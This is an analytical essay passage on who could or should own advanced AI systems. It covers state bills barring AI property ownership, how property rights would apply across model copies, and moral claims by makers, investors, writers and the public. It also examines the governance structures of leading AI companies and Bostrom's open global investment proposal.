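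Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would declare them nonsentient, or unable to feel, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Missouri's bill also rules out property ownership, according to Fox News. Either bill would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Ohio's ban on leading a business would also stop a system from controlling property indirectly, by running a company that owns it and deciding how to spend the company's money.

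The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say that "it is the human who transgressed", which is close to Bryson's concern. In a reply also published there, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship objected that the bill would settle by law whether a machine can have feelings. They have a point, because Ohio can make people liable without taking a position on whether machines can feel. Legal personhood does not depend on feeling, since companies have it and animals that feel pain do not.

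The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and argues that they close the question permanently. A legislature can still repeal them, but until it does, the courts may have little room to respond to new evidence.

### Who would hold the right if there were a thousand copies

Suppose the law let an AI system own property. The system earns $1 million for designing a vaccine, and then someone runs a thousand copies of it. It isn't obvious who owns the money.

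The right might belong to the model, meaning a particular set of weights, so that all the copies share one account. If there were 1,000 copies, one that signed a foolish contract would bind the other 999, which might be working for different customers and have no record of the deal. An open-weight model would be worse, because every downloader's copy would have an equal claim to the money. The law would also have to decide whether a slightly retrained model was still the same owner.

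If a system ran as 1,000 copies and each were a separate owner, the law could give $1 million earned by one copy entirely to that copy or divide it into $1,000 for each. Either way, anyone with enough chips could create new owners in minutes. A benefit paid to every owner, such as a free allowance of computing time, would cost 1,000 times as much as it would for a single copy. Debts would be hard to collect, because one copy could borrow money, pass it to another and shut down. And if each copy had a right to continue, a company might violate that right whenever it closed a session.

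*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the same difficulty for liability. Its example is an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, after which there could be one agent or eighteen. The paper separates "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to the people behind them, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes the AI entities from one another. If one company owned and launched all eighteen, a court could hold it responsible without deciding how many agents there were, but a system that owned itself would have no such company behind it.

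Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count copies of a system, but suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. That might describe copies working together on one plan, but it poorly describes a thousand copies with different instructions, working for a thousand customers.

A more workable rule would attach the property to a registered account, much as the law attaches a company's property to the company. Copying the system wouldn't create a second account, and creditors could claim against the account no matter which authorised copy had made the contract. But whoever kept the register would have to distinguish authorised copies from identical ones that someone else had started. A password wouldn't be enough, because anyone who copied a running system and its memory would copy the password too. A human trustee could approve each payment, but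 would then have much of the control that the property right was supposed to give the system.

A shared account also wouldn't settle how many beings count morally. If one running copy could suffer, a thousand copies could each suffer. The law might have to treat them as a single owner of property while protecting each copy from cruelty.

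## Who has a moral claim to own it

Suppose a company spends $10 billion of its investors' money, mostly on compute and engineers, to train a strong machine intelligence. It trains the system on 15 trillion tokens of public text without paying anyone for it, and takes many of its methods from papers that university researchers wrote on government grants. The engineers, the investors, the writers of the text, the taxpayers who funded the research and the people whose work the system will change could each argue that they should own at least part of it.

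They may not all be asking for the same thing. Someone with a claim to income should get some of the money the system earns. Someone with a claim to decide should have a say in what it does, who may use it and perhaps whether anyone builds it. Ordinary owners have both, but they can come apart. A pensioner with non-voting shares gets income without a say, and a citizen has a say over the army without drawing any income from it. An argument for paying people is therefore not yet an argument for making them owners. (If the system had interests of its own, that would be a further objection to anyone owning it.)

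### The people who made it

The classic argument for the makers comes from the English philosopher Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), who wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone in common. Applied to the company's model, it goes like this:

1. Everyone owns their own labour.
2. People who mix their labour with something that nobody else owns come to own it, if they leave "enough, and as good" for others.
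3. The makers mixed their labour with public text, which nobody else owned, and left enough for others.
4. So the makers own the model.

The company can count as the maker even though its engineers did the work. Locke says that a master owns the turf his servant cuts, and an AI engineer usually works on much better terms than that servant did.

The third premise is the weak one, because people wrote the public text, whereas the acorns in Locke's example grew without anyone's labor. The writers also put in far more hours than the engineers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed the writers typed 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at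 that rate, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as its training, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4.

Locke credits the value of a loaf of bread to the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and built the mill, as well as to the baker. This seems to support the writers' claim, but he is explaining why bread is valuable, not who owns it. The blacksmith who made the plough sold it, so he has no claim on the loaf. The company can't say the same of the writers because it never bought anything from them. It has to argue that it was entitled to use their text for free because it took nothing away from them.

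Locke's condition about leaving enough for others helps the company. He says that nobody is injured when another man takes a good drink from a river, because a whole river is left. Copying a web page leaves even more. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, reads the condition as a ban on taking something if others end up worse off because they can no longer use it. On this reading, a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals may sell it on any terms, because the chemicals are no scarcer than before. The company resembles this researcher in its use of text and published methods, but not in its use of chips, which others can't use while the company is using them. Nozick says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, or buy up all the water holes and do the same. If the company bought so many accelerators that nobody else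 could train a comparable system, its property rights in them would be limited too.

Nozick's theory doesn't support a claim by a translator who loses her job to the model, because he excludes losses from competition. That seems harsh when the competitor learned from her translations. But to object, she has to argue that the company wronged her by using her work, which is a different complaint from having too little left to use.

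Even if the argument succeeded, it is also unclear how much the makers would own. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The company worked on one set of weights, so it would most naturally own those weights. Nozick also holds that people who independently invent something should be free to use and sell it. A rival that trains its own system therefore takes nothing from the company, even if the two systems can do the same work. Labour might entitle the company to its model's income and to decide what the model does, but not to a monopoly on general AI.

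### The people who paid for it

Investors usually rely on a different argument, which doesn't depend on anyone deserving anything:

1. Training a strong machine intelligence costs billions of dollars.
2. Nobody will pay for it without exclusive rights that last long enough to earn the money back.
3. Society benefits when someone trains such a system.
4. So society should give developers exclusive rights.

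The evidence doesn't fit the second premise well if the premise means stronger rights than developers have now. Investors keep funding developers even though copyright in weights is doubtful and rivals have recently caught up within months. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was a record, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 and still sells access to the model.

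This suggests that secrecy and a head start of a few months can be enough to attract investment. It doesn't show that investors would pay if developers had no exclusivity at all, since Anthropic keeps its weights secret and some of its shareholders may wrongly expect a lasting lead.

Suppose the company in the example earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a rival matches it. It needs ten months to recover its $10 billion. If half of all such projects fail, investors will want the successful ones to earn back twice their cost, which takes 20 months. With a lead of only four months and little income afterwards, the company would lose money, so the incentive argument could justify some extra protection. But it could not justify a patent's 20 years, which is twelve times the 20 months the company would need.

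Nozick also supports a time limit, suggesting that a patent should last roughly as long as someone else would have taken to make the invention without knowing about the first one. The lag between leading models and their followers is probably shorter than this, because followers know that the leader succeeded, read what it publishes and sometimes train on its model's answers. Still, several companies were working towards each recent advance at once, so the right term is more likely to be a year or two than twenty.

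Investors can also be rewarded without exclusive rights. The Swedish political theorist Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, mentions publicly funded prizes. Voters or their representatives would choose what to reward, companies would recover their investment, and everyone could use the resulting models. A large enough prize would fully answer the incentive argument without giving investors any say over who uses the system. In practice, though, a government would have to know in advance what to reward, while investors can back ideas that officials have never heard of. This is a reason to let investors own some systems, but it no longer holds if prizes turn out to work.

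The third premise is also open to doubt. Furendal points out that how fast AI should progress is a question for democratic decision. If voters wanted strong machine intelligence to arrive later, they would have no reason to protect the investment that speeds it up.

### The people who wrote the text

A writer whose work is in the training data might argue:

1. The model couldn't do what it does without the text that people wrote.
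2. People whose work goes into a product deserve a share of its earnings, unless they agreed to give their work away.
3. Most of the writers never agreed to that.
4. So the company owes each of them a share.

Kandpal and Raffel describe a good objection to the second premise. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her employer's product much faster and gets a raise. Nobody thinks she owes the blogger part of her salary. If the company's model learned from text as she did, the company owes the text's writers nothing either.

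One difference is that the engineer doesn't then offer the blogger's readers an unlimited supply of posts. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) argues that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. "Theft" is an awkward word, since the artists still have all their pictures, but their complaint doesn't depend on it. They can object that a company used their work, without asking, to build a cheap substitute for it. That seems a fair grievance, and it is a reason to pay them something.

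Most of the people who wrote the text would receive little. The 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, writing them would take 6.25 billion hours and cost $24 billion, more than twice what the company spent on everything else. If a billion people wrote the text, each would get a single payment of $24.

Paying people for what their text adds to the model would give most of them even less, because deleting one person's posts hardly changes it. A tax wouldn't raise much per person either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out what India could pay its residents from a levy of 1 per cent on its whole digital economy:

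290 billion rupees ÷ 1.43 billion people ≈ 203 rupees a year,

or about 17 rupees a month.

Book authors have done much better. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books pays about $3,000 per book, and AP (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by July 2026, when a judge approved the settlement. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a 70,000-word novel would bring in $150. But the court had earlier ruled that training on the books was lawful and that downloading them from pirate sites was not. The $3,000 therefore reflects how Anthropic got the books and is little guide to what they contributed to Claude.

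When AI companies do buy text, the money mostly goes to whoever controls the collection. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) found in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote for free. *Le Monde*'s journalists, thanks to their union, get a quarter of what their newspaper earns from such a deal.

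*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside images from an AI system trained on both. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. If the platform pays nothing for data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales so that she stays. If it must share its AI revenue, that payment is enough to keep her, so the platform raises the price of creators' work and lets the AI system take all her customers. Both creators make more money, but consumers are worse off. The company in the example has already copied the writers' text, so they can't threaten to withdraw it and could lose their customers without being paid.

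None of this would make the writers owners. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training on their work, but this right would give them control over the use of their text, not over the finished model. Li (2019) goes further in *Data Ownership, Fraud and the Tainted AI*, arguing that people own the data they produce by their own labour, that developers have obtained much of it by deception, and that nobody fully owns what they make from unjustly acquired materials. For example, web users who were asked to type out distorted words thought they were only passing a security check, but they were also training Google's text recognition.

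Deception of this kind would call for a remedy, but most public text wasn't obtained that way. People who posted recipes on their blogs in 2009, for example, weren't tricked into it. Li also thinks that fair payment wouldn't be enough, because the finished system is a joint product and everyone who knowingly contributes should have a say in what happens to it. That argument is too broad, since it would also make a steelworks part-owner of every car made from its steel if it knew that its customer made cars. Li argues more convincingly that individuals have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers. Unions like the one at *Le Monde* address that problem without making a billion people joint owners of a model.

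### Data as a commons

Furendal accepts that licences could work for someone like Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose carefully described pictures had an outsized influence on early image generators. He thinks they fail for most data, because one person's share is worth almost nothing and people couldn't have agreed to a use they had never heard of. He gives four reasons for collective ownership of AI, and the first treats the data as something that belongs to everyone:

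1. The text, pictures and records that people have put online are a commons, built on the culture that earlier generations left.
2. AI companies have enclosed this commons to make private products.
3. Those who enclose a commons owe the people who shared it a fair part of the value.
4. So AI companies owe everyone a part of what their systems earn.

The third premise goes back at least to 1797, when Thomas Paine argued that landowners owed compensation to everyone who had lost access to the land, to be paid as a grant to each person at 21. On this view, the company owes something even to people who never wrote anything online, and nobody has to work out whose posts mattered.

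The second premise is much harder to defend, because a company that copies a website doesn't stop anyone else from using it, whereas a landlord who fenced a village common kept the villagers' sheep out. Furendal compares the data to a stream on which AI companies build power stations. The companies own the electricity, but the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another station. Locke similarly said that the water in a fountain belongs to everyone until somebody draws it into a pitcher.

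Furendal replies that the first companies could cheaply copy a web full of good human writing, an opportunity that won't return. They have now used most of that writing, machine-written pages are crowding out the rest, and the news organisations that produced some of the best text are losing their income. Later developers would have to train on other models' output, which risks "model collapse", where errors build up from one generation of models to the next.

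Furendal took the claims about exhausted data and model collapse from a 2024 report, and later evidence has weakened the second. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) still cites model collapse as a danger, which it is if each generation learns mainly from the unfiltered output of the last. But developers keep the older human text and select the machine-written examples, for instance by running a generated program to see whether it works. Leading models have improved quickly since 2024 while learning increasingly from such examples. Companies even deliberately train one model on the output of another, a process called distillation. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that synthetic data can replace some human data but not all of it, especially for unusual cases and new subjects.

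The claim about exhausted data has held up better. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe developers turning to private collections as they use up public ones, and websites increasingly restricting automated copying. Newcomers therefore find some of the data closed to them. But Reddit and other platforms imposed much of that restriction, so the argument applies to them at least as well as to AI companies. Some data is also still open, since anyone can download Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers have used.

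Instead of arguing from enclosure, Furendal could use an idea he also discusses from the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. Van Parijs regards the taxes that would fund a basic income as fees for the private use of what we have all inherited. This argument doesn't require anyone to have lost access to anything. But surgeons and novelists also earn their living from inherited knowledge, so the argument supports taxing everyone who profits from it, with AI companies perhaps paying the most.

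Taxpayers are in a similar position. They funded the research behind the company's methods, and universities published it for anyone to use. If the government had made shares or cheap access a condition of its grants, it could insist on them. Without such terms, it has no better claim to this model than to any other product that uses the same papers, although it can tax the profits from all of these products.

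Furendal concludes that the commons argument shows only that companies must share their gains fairly. A basic income or a grant could distribute those gains while companies kept their models.

### Everyone the system affects

Furendal's other three reasons look at what the system will do to people, whoever supplied the data. One is that it could undermine the welfare state. Suppose a country produces goods worth $100 billion. Workers earn $60 billion and pay 30 per cent tax, and owners of capital earn $40 billion and pay 15 per cent. The government collects

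$18 billion + $6 billion = $24 billion.

If AI cuts the workers' share to $30 billion and output stays the same, it collects

$9 billion + $10.5 billion = $19.5 billion,

just as more people need support.

Raising the tax on capital to 21.4 per cent would close the gap, so there seems to be little need for the public to own anything. Furendal answers that people resent taxes as confiscation but might accept dividends from shares that a public fund held for them. He may be right about the politics, but a company that has to hand over its shares is likely to call that confiscation too, and calling the payments dividends doesn't give the public a better moral claim.

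The next reason is about decisions. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in firms. In outline:

1. People who have to live under an organisation's binding decisions are entitled to a vote on them.
2. Firms, like states, make binding decisions.
3. So the people who live under a firm's decisions are entitled to a vote on them.

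A common reply is that an employee can resign more easily than a citizen can emigrate. That is less true in a town with one large employer, but true enough of an AI engineer with several job offers. Even if the original argument works, it supports giving votes to the people the firm governs, mainly its employees. In the example, a few thousand well-paid engineers would take over from the shareholders, and the translator would still have no say.

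To include the translator, Furendal extends the principle to everyone a decision applies to. She can't resign from a labour market that the company has transformed, so she may have a stronger complaint than its engineers. But the broader principle covers a great deal, including a shopkeeper put out of business by a supermarket, and we don't normally think the shopkeeper should have had a vote. Defenders would have to limit the principle to effects that are severe and hard to avoid, which a strong machine intelligence might well have. Even then, people could get their say through laws, licences or seats on the company's board, without owning the company.

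Furendal thinks the last reason makes the best case for collective ownership:

1. A company that owned a strong machine intelligence could become extremely rich and powerful.
2. Such companies can get their way with governments, by lobbying or by threatening to invest elsewhere.
3. They could therefore weaken the taxes and regulations that were supposed to restrain them.
4. So a democracy has to change who owns the system, and not only tax and regulate the owner.

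This explains why the earlier remedies might fail. A tax of 21.4 per cent has no effect if the company can persuade the legislature to repeal it. The same could happen without a monopoly, because four or five rival companies may all want the same taxes abolished.

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. If the danger is concentrated power, splitting up the company or capping how much of the industry one shareholder can own might reduce it, and transferring the system to the state might increase it. Furendal admits that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership where the state isn't democratically controlled. A government that already had an army and a police force would be a particularly dangerous sole owner. The argument gives the public a strong claim to prevent anyone from holding that much power, but not necessarily a claim to hold it itself.

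### Income and decisions

The table gives the most that each argument seems to support in the example.

| Argument | Income | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The makers' labour | What this model earns, but not what rivals' models earn | What this model does, within limits that protect others |
| The incentive to invest | Enough to cover the cost and the risk | Control only if prizes or similar rewards won't work |
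| The writers' contribution | A payment or royalty | How others use their text |
| Data as a commons | A share for everyone, through taxes or grants | None |
| State-funded research | Whatever the grant terms require, otherwise ordinary taxes | Whatever the grant terms require |
| The threat to the welfare state | Higher taxes on capital, or dividends | None |
| Democracy in firms | None | Votes for employees, and for others only on a broader principle |
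| The threat to democracy | None | A public right to prevent concentrated power |

Only the labour argument supports anything close to full private ownership, and it covers only one model. It also allows heavy taxes unless one adds, as Nozick does, that people have a nearly absolute right to what they earn. Most of the other claims to income can be met together. If the company earns $12 billion a year, it could pay $4 billion of that in taxes and royalties and still recover its investors' $10 billion in 15 months.

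The arguments about decisions are harder to reconcile. Suppose the company wants its system to run a government's surveillance of citizens. Its investors may want the contract, its engineers may refuse to work on it, and the citizens may want a ban. Paying each of them more would not settle who gets to decide. A vote in the company's home country would not settle it either if the citizens under surveillance live elsewhere. Furendal notes that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might give Americans more power while leaving most of the world with none.

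## Ownership by companies and their shareholders

Companies own today's leading systems, to the extent that anyone does, and shareholders own the companies. But the leading developers have given most of the income to one group and most of the power to another.

### Shares, votes and boards

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that 980 million of its shares would go on sale to the public at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in all. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the buyers got a little over 5 per cent of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock:

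- *Class A*, which the public can buy, carries a part of the profits and one vote per share.
- *Class N* carries the same income but almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners.
- *Class F* is a single share belonging to the seven co-founders' joint company. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters and no income.
- *Class T* belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the board. It has no income either.
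- *Class E* goes to employees, who can vote with it on a few matters only. It also has no income.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That comes to about 9 per cent of the company, but their Class F share lets them outvote all other shareholders, even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

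The trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to keep running Anthropic as long as enough of them stay.

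OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later took investors' money through a company that capped their returns. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, it replaced this arrangement in October 2025 with an ordinary share structure under the nonprofit's control, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft with about 27 per cent, though later share sales will have reduced both. The foundation appoints the company's directors. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026, when it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

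Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional company whose shares carry unequal votes. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* reports that Google's founders had 51.5 per cent of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2023. Those votes came from their holding of ten-vote shares, which made up only about 6 per cent of the company.

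### Control through cloud supply

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they supply much of the compute that Claude runs on. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about ten times what it raised from the public.

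A supplier in this position can influence a developer without having any voting rights. It can decide who gets scarce new chips first, or ask for early access to a model in return for capacity. Common Wealth, a British think tank, describes how this worked between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft made part of its investment as credit for its own cloud service. It also got the technology behind ChatGPT months before the public did and could build it into its own software ahead of competitors.

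OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it could not make the decision last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to leave with him, and he was back in charge five days after his dismissal. The staff's willingness to leave was probably the main reason the board failed, but they could threaten to continue their work elsewhere partly because Microsoft had the computers they needed.

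Cloud companies also depend on the AI companies they supply. A cloud company that has built data centres for one enormous customer would lose a great deal by cutting that customer off, and may not be allowed to under its contract. Common Wealth's argument is therefore stronger for a start-up with no alternative supplier than for Anthropic, which has several suppliers. Google's position is still peculiar, because it profits from Anthropic as a shareholder and a supplier while competing with it.

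### Whether a public mission binds

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that they build AI to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows a board to pursue the company's mission alongside profit.

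The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost shareholders $5 billion and make a serious accident somewhat less likely. The directors may either delay the model or release it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, protects a director's decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

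Only shareholders can sue the company for neglecting its mission. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls this a "hollow remedy", since most of the harm from AI falls on other people. In Delaware, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, they can instead own shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. For Anthropic, 2 per cent would be $30 billion. Going public lowered the threshold to about 24,100 shares, although the case would be no easier to win.

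Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the three developers' structures with their conduct and finds that structure alone doesn't keep a company to its mission. The companies chose very different legal forms, yet in her view they all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of financial interest. She argues that the cost of training and running models pushes them to do this, and that selling shares to the public will increase the pressure.

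"Any conflict" is too strong, because Anthropic gives up sales by not offering Mythos 5 to the general public, though this also protects the model against distillation. Comparing three competing companies is also a poor test of what structure can do, since pressure from rivals could hide a difference that would appear in a less competitive market. But these are the conditions in which someone is likely to build a strong machine intelligence, so Lévesque's finding matters even if it wouldn't hold in others.

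OpenAI's history supports her. Agafonow and Pérez compared it with a nonprofit corporation and concluded that its safeguards against interference from financial backers had failed. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, thinks the 2025 structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit form for businesses adding a social purpose, but OpenAI already had the purpose and was making room for profit. Elon Musk, an early donor to the nonprofit, sued to undo the conversion. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

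Lévesque points to shareholder activism and securities law as ways to hold developers to their word. Activism has little force at Anthropic while the founders control the votes. Securities law looks more promising, because a listed company that misleads investors about something important faces lawsuits and fines. But it punishes false statements rather than harm, so a company can protect itself by promising less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic already plays down in its filing how much it would pay for safety.

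### What a careful developer can do about its rivals

Even if a mission bound one developer perfectly, it might not protect the public from the others. Gans (2025) models this problem formally in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*. He makes assumptions that favour the careful developer, namely that the risks from general AI are real, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will pay for it even if it doesn't maximise profit. He still concludes that the careful developer and its funders can't prevent the harm from unrestricted products that ordinary companies release.

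The result comes from reasoning backwards from the point when an unrestricted product is on sale. The careful developer can then keep customers away from it only by competing, which would cost more than its funders will pay. Rivals can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back.

Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 a month for the unrestricted product and $80 for the safe one, and each costs $10 a month to supply. The rival can cut its price to $10 without making a loss, which leaves the customer $90 better off. To match that, the careful developer would have to pay the customer $10 a month, losing $20 a month on each customer. With 500 million customers, it would lose $10 billion a month. If it charges $10 instead and breaks even, the rival can charge just under $30 and take the whole market. The rival expects this, so it builds the unrestricted product.

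In this example, the safe product loses because its restrictions make it less useful to the buyer. Many businesses would pay more for a system that reliably stays within its instructions, so a careful developer could win their business at a profit. But someone who wants help breaking into a bank prefers the unrestricted product, and such customers are the most likely to cause harm.

In an earlier version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans concluded more strongly that the careful developer had neither the incentive nor the ability to hold back its rivals' products. Both versions concern what the developer can achieve by competing. It can still control its own system, and a government can ban the dangerous product for everyone. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view of its own position. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow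 down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

### Open global investment

If companies are going to build general AI anyway, one could try to change who owns them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model with five elements:

1. People and institutions all over the world can buy shares in the developers.
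2. Governments and developers make it harder for anyone to expropriate those shares.
3. The developers adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary large companies, for instance a board that meets more often.
4. A government sets rules for responsible development, or becomes a partner in it.
5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one developer or several. If there were one, the host government might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. Foreign governments, even hostile ones, could buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, although Bostrom would like both income and votes to be widely spread.

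Worldwide shareholding is supposed to spread the benefits because dividends and gains from rising share prices go to investors in many countries, not just the host. It is also supposed to make conflict less likely because people don't usually attack what they own. A state with 20 per cent of a company worth $10 trillion would lose $2 trillion by wrecking it. Its richest and most powerful citizens might hold shares too, and press their government to leave the company alone. A country that was falling behind could buy shares in the leading company instead of racing or resorting to sabotage.

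This argument seems right about money but weaker about security. Dividends won't do much to reassure a government that fears military defeat, and the host might refuse to sell it the most capable systems. Bostrom accepts that countries such as China would probably keep their own projects. He claims only that shares might make those projects less urgent, and might be the deciding factor if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. The US government can also freeze foreign holdings in a crisis, so the shares may give a rival the least reason for restraint when tensions are highest.

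Bostrom compares his model mainly with a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with joint international projects. He thinks his is quicker to set up, needs less public money, relies on laws that courts already enforce, and suits the people who now run and fund the developers. None of these models would stop rival projects without further measures. He concedes that a joint project between governments might seem more legitimate, and that foreign investors would prefer not to have their profits taxed in America first. He prefers his model only tentatively and offers it as an option to compare with others.

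### People without capital

The obvious objection is that people who can't afford shares get nothing. Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence each, but asks "compared to what?" To answer, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States nationalised general AI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be

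1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

By this measure, private ownership is slightly more equal than ownership by one rich country. But the measure doesn't show who gains. A poor American has a stake only under nationalisation, a rich European has one only under open investment, and a farmer in Malawi gets nothing directly under either.

The comparison also depends on votes following shares. In Bostrom's own illustration, one class has a single vote per share and another has 1,000. If 1 per cent of a company's shares belonged to the powerful class and 99 per cent to the ordinary one, the powerful class would have

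1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91 per cent

of the votes. The coefficient for share ownership then describes who gets the income, but not who decides.

Bostrom gives three further replies. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people who can't. Countries could tax the profits and spend the money on everyone. And if general AI produced almost unlimited wealth, a small gift from one generous owner could make everybody rich, although Bostrom warns against relying on this.

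Taxes would do the most for people without savings, but they work through states rather than shareholding, and the largest part of the revenue would go to the host country. Buying a few shares does little for someone whose job is at risk. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for ordinary investors. That is at most 196 million shares, or about 1 per cent of the company. A worker who invested $830 would own ten shares. If the price rose tenfold, they would be worth $8,300, a little over half of a year's full-time pay at the American federal minimum wage.

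By the time the public can buy shares, much of the gain may already have gone to founders and early investors. In the comments on a later version of Bostrom's paper, one commenter describes turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of catastrophe. The company's value has since risen 1,500-fold. The commenter objects that the paper's model gives a vast reward to founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on extreme gains, such as an extra 10 per cent on those above $1 trillion, so long as they didn't approach confiscation.

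### Shareholders and daily decisions

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint managers, and the managers decide from day to day which systems to train and whom to sell them to. Many people own shares through funds that vote on their behalf. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

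He replies that representative democracy works similarly, because citizens also leave decisions to a small number of people. But citizens can vote out a government, while Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out its board, since the trust elects the majority and the founders' share can decide the remaining seats. The company's listing brought it closer to Bostrom's first element by letting many more people buy its shares, but it gave them little say.

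If research sped up sharply, shareholders would matter even less. Bostrom himself argues that rules would then come too late, and that much would depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. He would tie the company closely to the host government, through regular meetings with a task force, officials inside the company or a permanent oversight board. That might work, but it would replace the influence of shareholders around the world with that of one government.

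Critics also worry that insiders would use the company for their own benefit, for example by training a system to favour its builders over other shareholders. Bostrom answers that officials and charity executives abuse their positions too. He adds that open investment has two veto points, because either the company or the government can refuse to release a system, whereas a state-run project has only one. The second veto helps when only one of them is reckless, but not when both want the same dangerous thing, such as a system for winning elections.

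### Seizure and direction by the host state

The more valuable the company became, the more its host government would want to take it over. Bostrom's main answer is that American law protects property better than it protects international promises. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, and Congress ended the arrangement in 1946. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

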